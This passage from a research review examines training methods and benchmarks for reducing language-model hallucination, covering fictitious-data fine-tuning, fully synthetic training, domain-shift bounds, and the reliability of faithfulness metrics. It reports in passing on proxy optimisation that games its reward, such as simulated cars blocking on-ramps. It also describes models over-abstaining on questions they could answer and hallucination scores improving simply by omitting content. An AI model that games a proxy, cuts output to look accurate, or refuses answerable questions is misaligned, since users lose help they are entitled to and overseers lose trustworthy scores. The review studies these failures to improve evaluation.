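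The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when given no documents. The first two rows give the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers. Prereq-Tune used only fictitious training data for the long answers and a mixture of fictitious and real data for the short ones.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | Prereq-Tune's data, no first stage | Prereq-Tune |
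|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 32.7 | 15.4 | 45.3 |
| Descriptions of medical topics | 69.9 | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| Short factual questions (PopQA) | 46.4 | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Comparing two facts (HotpotQA) | 61.8 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Connecting two facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 10.3 | 26.2 |

Without the first stage, training on the same data gave worse scores than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure, as one would expect from Gekhman and colleagues' findings. With the first stage, the largest gain was in biographies, which also became shorter, falling from an average of 20.8 claims to 16.0. Multiplying these averages by the accuracies suggests that correct claims rose slightly, from about 6.8 to 7.2 per biography, while wrong ones fell from about 14 to 9. The improvement therefore didn't come only from writing less, but more than half of the claims were still wrong. The gains on short questions were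 much smaller.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the second set of weights uses the first. They trained two new sets of fact weights on contradictory facts about the same fictitious people. The model's answers matched whichever set was in place about 95% of the time.

The method can also teach a model to abstain, by leaving some facts out of the first stage and making "I don't know" the correct answer to questions about them. The resulting model abstained on 85.6% of the questions it didn't know the answer to, but also on 33.6% of those it did. A baseline trained on real data scored almost the same, at 85.3% and 35.5%, so over-abstention remained a serious problem with fictitious data.

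### Training a model entirely on synthetic text

*It's All Training* (2026), from researchers at PleIAs and several universities, describes models trained only on synthetic text, whereas Prereq-Tune adjusts a model already trained on ordinary text. The training data, SYNTH, consists of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For 20% of the questions that teach facts, the target response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers included these because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always answer.

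The SYNTH paper tested models with questions on 500 subjects from the source articles and checked each claim in their answers against the article. Factual precision is the share of claims that the article supports, excluding those it neither supports nor contradicts. The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The largest SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 81.7%. The paper claims the highest precision in every size group, but two comparable models scored slightly higher, at 82.6% and 82.9%.

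This test favours SYNTH, since its training data repeatedly covers those subjects. On 600 articles outside the source set, the largest SYNTH model abstained 67% of the time, up from 20%, and its precision fell to 62%, so over a third of its checkable claims were wrong. OLMoE, a web-trained model with similar computation per token, abstained only 7% of the time and had 81% precision. The SYNTH model evidently abstains more on subjects its training data covers less, but it still makes many false claims about them.

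The models' hedging is only a rough guide to their accuracy. They mark steps in their reasoning as certain or uncertain. When uncertain marks outnumbered certain ones, the three larger models' factual scores were 4 to 10 points lower, and they made about 15% to 20% fewer claims. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, also made slightly fewer claims, but its claims were no less accurate. The ablations in the main text remove the reasoning but keep the refusals, so they don't show how much of the abstention comes from the 20% of questions answered with refusals.

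### Whether the gains carry over

Most of these methods have published results for only one of the situations in which a model might invent something. The table summarises the results for methods that target a single situation.

| Training | Document lacks the answer | No document | Summaries and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOE | Untested | Accuracy kept | Fewer grounding errors |
| Unanswerable maths | Untested | More abstention, unnecessary refusals not measured | Untested |
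| Passages with and without the answer | Fewer unsupported answers | Invention untested | Untested |
| Prereq-Tune | Untested | Fewer false claims | Untested |

A gain in one column may not imply a gain in another. Suppose a user asks for Bobby Moore's birthplace and supplies a passage that doesn't give it. A model trained to use its own knowledge should answer if it can, but one trained to stay within the passage should abstain. Zhang and colleagues count even a correct answer as an error here. They found such answers in every model they tested, and in most model families the larger models gave them more often. Prereq-Tune, which strengthens the use of memory, could make this worse unless training also teaches the model when not to rely on memory.

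Better grounding in long answers doesn't guarantee abstention either, since Pham and colleagues' reward improved the first and weakened the second.

Summarising also calls for a different response from abstention, because a model should refuse a question that the document doesn't answer, but a summary should leave out the missing detail and report the rest. A model could learn to write "I don't know" and still include the invented decision to move to Harbour Street in its summary.

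Clinical notes come closest to requiring both abstention and grounded writing, since some of their fixed sections may have to stay empty. It would be direct evidence of transfer from abstention to grounded writing if a model trained on Zhang and colleagues' paired passages left the test results blank more often when nobody mentioned any, without dropping results that the doctor did mention. The 207 conversations that Jones and colleagues used would be enough for a first test.

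## How well a synthetic score predicts faithfulness on real documents

Lists of names are much easier to check than clinical notes, so the synthetic score would be a convenient guide to progress on documents. Whether it works as a guide depends partly on how much the synthetic and real prompts differ. Learning theory describes the effect of such differences exactly for a simpler problem.

### A bound on error in a new domain

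Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. An example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts a new user's. They call the first kind of data the source domain and the second the target domain. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is

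target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

- The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it learned from.
- The divergence, d, compares the two domains. Take any two classifiers of the type in use and find how often they disagree in each domain. d is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- λ is the error on the source plus the error on the target for the single classifier that minimises this sum. A large λ means that no classifier of this type does well on both.

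How well a synthetic score predicts faithfulness depends largely on how much the synthetic tasks differ from real documents. A language model that never invents anything and one that avoids inventing only when the prompt is a list of names would behave alike on every list, so no test on lists could tell them apart. They would still differ on every transcript where the second model invents something.

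One can estimate d without labelled answers by training another classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it misclassifies a share a of the source examples and a share b of the target examples, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). Strictly, this classifier has to be one that marks where two of the original classifiers disagree. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Similar domains | Domains easily told apart |
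|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of each domain misidentified | 45% | 1% |
| d/2 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| λ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bound on target error | 0.13 | 1.01 |

The bound in the last column guarantees nothing, because it is at least 1 and no error rate can exceed 1. The source error is nearly zero, but the bound is still this large because a list of a hundred names and a meeting transcript are very easy to tell apart.

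A bound this loose doesn't predict failure either, and Orca's clinical notes did improve after training on names. The theorem also covers only classifiers that answer yes or no. It applies to text generation only by analogy, because a meeting, for example, has many acceptable summaries.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of source and target examples. If target examples have weight w in the training error, the gap between that weighted error and the target error is at most (1 − w)(d/2 + λ). For the domains in the last column, setting w to 0.5 limits the gap to 0.5. By analogy, adding some documents with checked answers should make the result depend less on how similar the domains are. SynTra's reference data doesn't do this, because nobody had checked those answers for grounding.

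### Predicting a score and improving it

A synthetic test might predict which models are more faithful to real documents, and training on it might make a model more faithful. Correlating many models' scores on the synthetic test with their scores on real documents addresses only the first possibility. Larger and better-trained models tend to do well on most tests, so the two scores can rise together even if training on the synthetic task doesn't improve faithfulness on real documents.

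Training on a proxy can destroy its correlation with the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the behaviour of some starting policy, such as a model before further training. In one of the paper's simulations, the true goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated with ordinary drivers. But when reinforcement learning maximised average speed, the autonomous cars it controlled blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them never got onto it.

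Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, training raised it to 16.81, and with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, to 16.94. Both penalised results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified by measuring the true reward. A trainer who can't measure faithfulness on documents can't choose the penalty strength this way.

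Their theorem relates the outcome to the strength of the correlation, r, and to how far the model has moved. If training raises the proxy by g standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

standard deviations. The χ² divergence grows quickly when a model starts doing things it rarely did before. Suppose r is 0.9 and g is 2. With χ² = 1, the true reward is certain to rise by at least 1.7 standard deviations. With χ² = 100, the formula gives −2.6, so even a correlation of 0.9 no longer rules out a large loss.

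Synthetic training carries an added risk because r compares two rewards for the same behaviour, while a score on names and a score on summaries come from different prompts. A correlation across models can't replace r, because it measures how models differ, not how one model's outputs vary. In CANOE's early run, for example, short answers improved while long ones became useless.

### Correlations between synthetic and realistic tests

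The correlation across models is useful to anyone who uses a synthetic test to choose a model. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ranked 35 instruction-tuned models on synthetic and realistic tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The original needle-in-a-haystack test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with each kind of realistic task. For the average score on RULER, a broader set of synthetic tests, the correlation was below 0.85. No single synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 across the realistic tasks.

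Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks are poor predictors. That conclusion is a little harsh if some correlations are close to these limits, since a task with a rank correlation of 0.8 would separate good models from bad ones fairly well, though it wouldn't reliably identify the better of two good models. The table shows some of the paper's scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Answers with citations | Summaries |
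|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 7.5 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 2.9 | 27.0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |

Four of these models had perfect needle scores, but their summary scores ranged from 18.1 to 43.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro had by far the lowest needle score and the best summaries. It answered questions on retrieved passages well, so its low needle score probably reflects a quirk of the test rather than an inability to find text.

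Most models scored close to either 0% or 100% on the needle test, which leaves few differences between models to correlate with other scores. A test can also fail to separate models when their scores are middling. On a number look-up task in *CoPE*, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Synthetic tests with distracting needles predicted realistic performance better than those without them, and questions on real retrieved passages predicted it better still. HotpotQA scores had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about whole books. A program can check HotpotQA answers by looking for a known string, so a trainer can use real text and still score answers easily.

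Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, designed a synthetic test to be closer to real reading. Each context consists of fictional biographies, one of which contains the answer, so the surrounding text is on a similar subject. Across 12 models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores and 0.559 with RULER scores. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.55 to 0.96 and 0 to 0.86, respectively.

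Yang and colleagues' test also includes two tasks closer to grounding, which they group under trustworthiness. In one, the model has to cite the biography it used. In the other, it has to refuse to answer when the information is missing. They found no clear correlation between scores on these tasks and scores for understanding and reasoning. GPT-4o ranked first in both understanding and reasoning but lower on citations and refusals. In HELMET, giving correct answers and giving valid citations were similarly not strongly correlated.

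This makes the high overall correlations less reassuring. HELMET mostly measures whether a model finds and uses the right information. Even its precision score for summaries compares the output with a reference summary, so a true detail from the document can count as unsupported if the reference leaves it out. None of these correlations directly relates a synthetic score to the rate of grounding errors.

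### The same facts in short and long answers

Many synthetic tasks require answers of a few words, while document tasks require paragraphs. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 facts. Each model answered every question separately and then answered the same questions in groups of five. The models were given no document, so their mistakes are factual errors rather than grounding errors.

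For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. Some agreement would occur by chance. If a model answered 45% of the short questions and 40% of the grouped ones correctly, with no connection between the two, the results would still agree for 51% of the facts. An observed agreement of 75% is about halfway between that and perfect agreement. Every model got more facts wrong both times than right both times. These figures measure agreement on individual facts, not the correlation between models' overall scores.

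Accuracy in the grouped answers fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The decline may come from answering several questions together, though later questions may also have been harder. ul Islam and colleagues also report that errors cascade, citing a drop in accuracy from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. Half of their topics come from very popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones, so a run of errors may just mean that the topic is hard. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found lower precision in longer responses, but only a weak and short-lived effect of one error on the next.

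### How reliable the measurements on documents are

Faithfulness scores on real documents can also be wrong, because the score for a long output is usually assigned by another model. Rules that work on short answers often fail on long ones. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), exact match never found a match in long answers, so it yielded no correlation, and most other measures also had weaker correlations on long answers than on short ones.

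Si and colleagues scored CANOE's long answers with MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that was itself trained on manufactured errors. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 generated the synthetic training data, which includes realistic factual mistakes. The best version has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at 1/400 of the cost. But a checker trained on GPT-4's data may miss some of the same errors as GPT-4, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated checkers.

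Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied six automatic measures to existing summaries and answers based on long documents. For each sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences, either alone or with two neighbouring sentences on each side. Each measure then compared the sentence with these excerpts. The table shows the average scores of three measures for the narrow and wider excerpts. MiniCheck here is a larger version with 7 billion parameters.

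| Measure | Science fiction stories | Court judgments | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| UniEval | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Experts wrote the story summaries, so most of the content is unlikely to be invented. But MiniCheck gave them very low scores, probably because the excerpts left out the evidence. The measures don't share a calibrated scale, but if a cut-off of 0.5 were applied to these averages, the story summaries would fail with MiniCheck and pass with UniEval. For court judgments, wider excerpts raised AlignScore's average for the same summaries from 0.36 to 0.64.

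Mujahid and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the texts without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or compressing them. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries fell considerably, but MiniCheck's barely changed except when statements were rewritten as equivalent negative ones. The researchers regard MiniCheck as relatively robust, but its average score was only 0.11 and couldn't fall much further, so some of this stability may be a floor effect. They didn't compare any of the measures with human ratings, so the experiment can show that a measure is inconsistent but not which measure is right.

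Several measures also gave lower scores to general statements about stories and judgments, whose evidence is spread over many passages. For example, "the team is worried about costs" may need support from a dozen remarks, while "the lease ends in June" needs only one. Training with such a measure would encourage the model to copy specific details from single sentences.

Judges can agree well with people when the comparison text is short. Yen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall on summaries of novels. Ul Islam and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on 94.8% of long answers. Both judges compared the output with a reference text or answer. Checking a summary against a whole novel or a long transcript is harder, and the FACTS Grounding judges missed many ungrounded responses.

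### How leaving things out lowers the rate

Even with a perfect judge, the hallucination rate wouldn't be a sufficient measure, because it doesn't count omissions. Suppose a model summarises many meetings, each with 12 important points. Every summary has ten statements, each with an independent 5% chance of being ungrounded, and each supported statement covers a different point. Deleting the second half of every summary would leave the expected share of ungrounded statements at 5%, but would cut the average number of important points covered from 9.5 to 4.75.

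| | Whole summary | First half only |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per summary | 10 | 5 |
| Statements supported by the transcript | 95% | 95% |
| Summaries with at least one grounding error | 40% | 23% |
| Important points covered | 79% | 40% |

The hallucination rate falls by over 17 points, almost as much as Orca's did on clinical notes, though the remaining statements are exactly as they were. (Orca's entity counts suggest that its improvement was not of this kind.)

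Counting supported statements instead of faultless summaries solves the problem only if errors are spread evenly through the summary. Suppose the error rate is 2% in the first half and 8% in the second, so the average is still 5%. Deleting the second half corrects nothing, but it raises the share of supported statements from 95% to 98% and cuts the hallucination rate from 40% to 10%. Only the coverage figure shows that content was removed.

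### What a transfer test should report

A transfer test should therefore report the share of statements that the context supports, the share of important points covered, and the length of the outputs, before and after training. People have to list the important points for each document, but only once, because the same list works for every model. Readers can use the lengths to work out how much improvement to expect from brevity alone. If training shortened the ten-statement summaries to seven statements and left the error rate per statement at 5%, the hallucination rate would fall from 40% to 30%.

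The test should also use the fact that each model answers the same prompts before and after training. Let b be the number of documents with an error only before training, and c the number with an error only afterwards. The change in standard errors is then approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The rates that Jones and colleagues report limit the possible values of b and c. The number of Orca's 207 clinical notes with a detected hallucination fell from about 97 to 59. At most 156 notes can have changed verdict (b + c), so z is at least 3.0. Vicuna's number fell from about 104 to 88, and z exceeds 2 only if fewer than 64 verdicts changed. This calculation doesn't cover random variation in training, which can only be measured by repeating the training with different random seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues used five.

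Each output needs more than one judge, preferably from unrelated model families. Studies should publish the judges' instructions and report each judge's results separately, because an average would hide cases where an improvement appears under only one judge. People should also rate a sample of outputs from before and after training, because a judge that is accurate on the original model's style may be less accurate on the trained model's.

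At least some of the document tasks should not be used to choose the settings. SynTra's meeting questions and clinical notes meet this condition, but its search answers don't fully meet it, because Jones and colleagues tuned Orca on other questions from the same dataset. The test should also include documents that don't contain the answer, because finding information and refusing to invent it seem to be fairly separate abilities.

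Finally, the test should include the control that SynTra lacked, a run that trains the model on a task where it makes mistakes but doesn't invent anything, such as reversing sentences.
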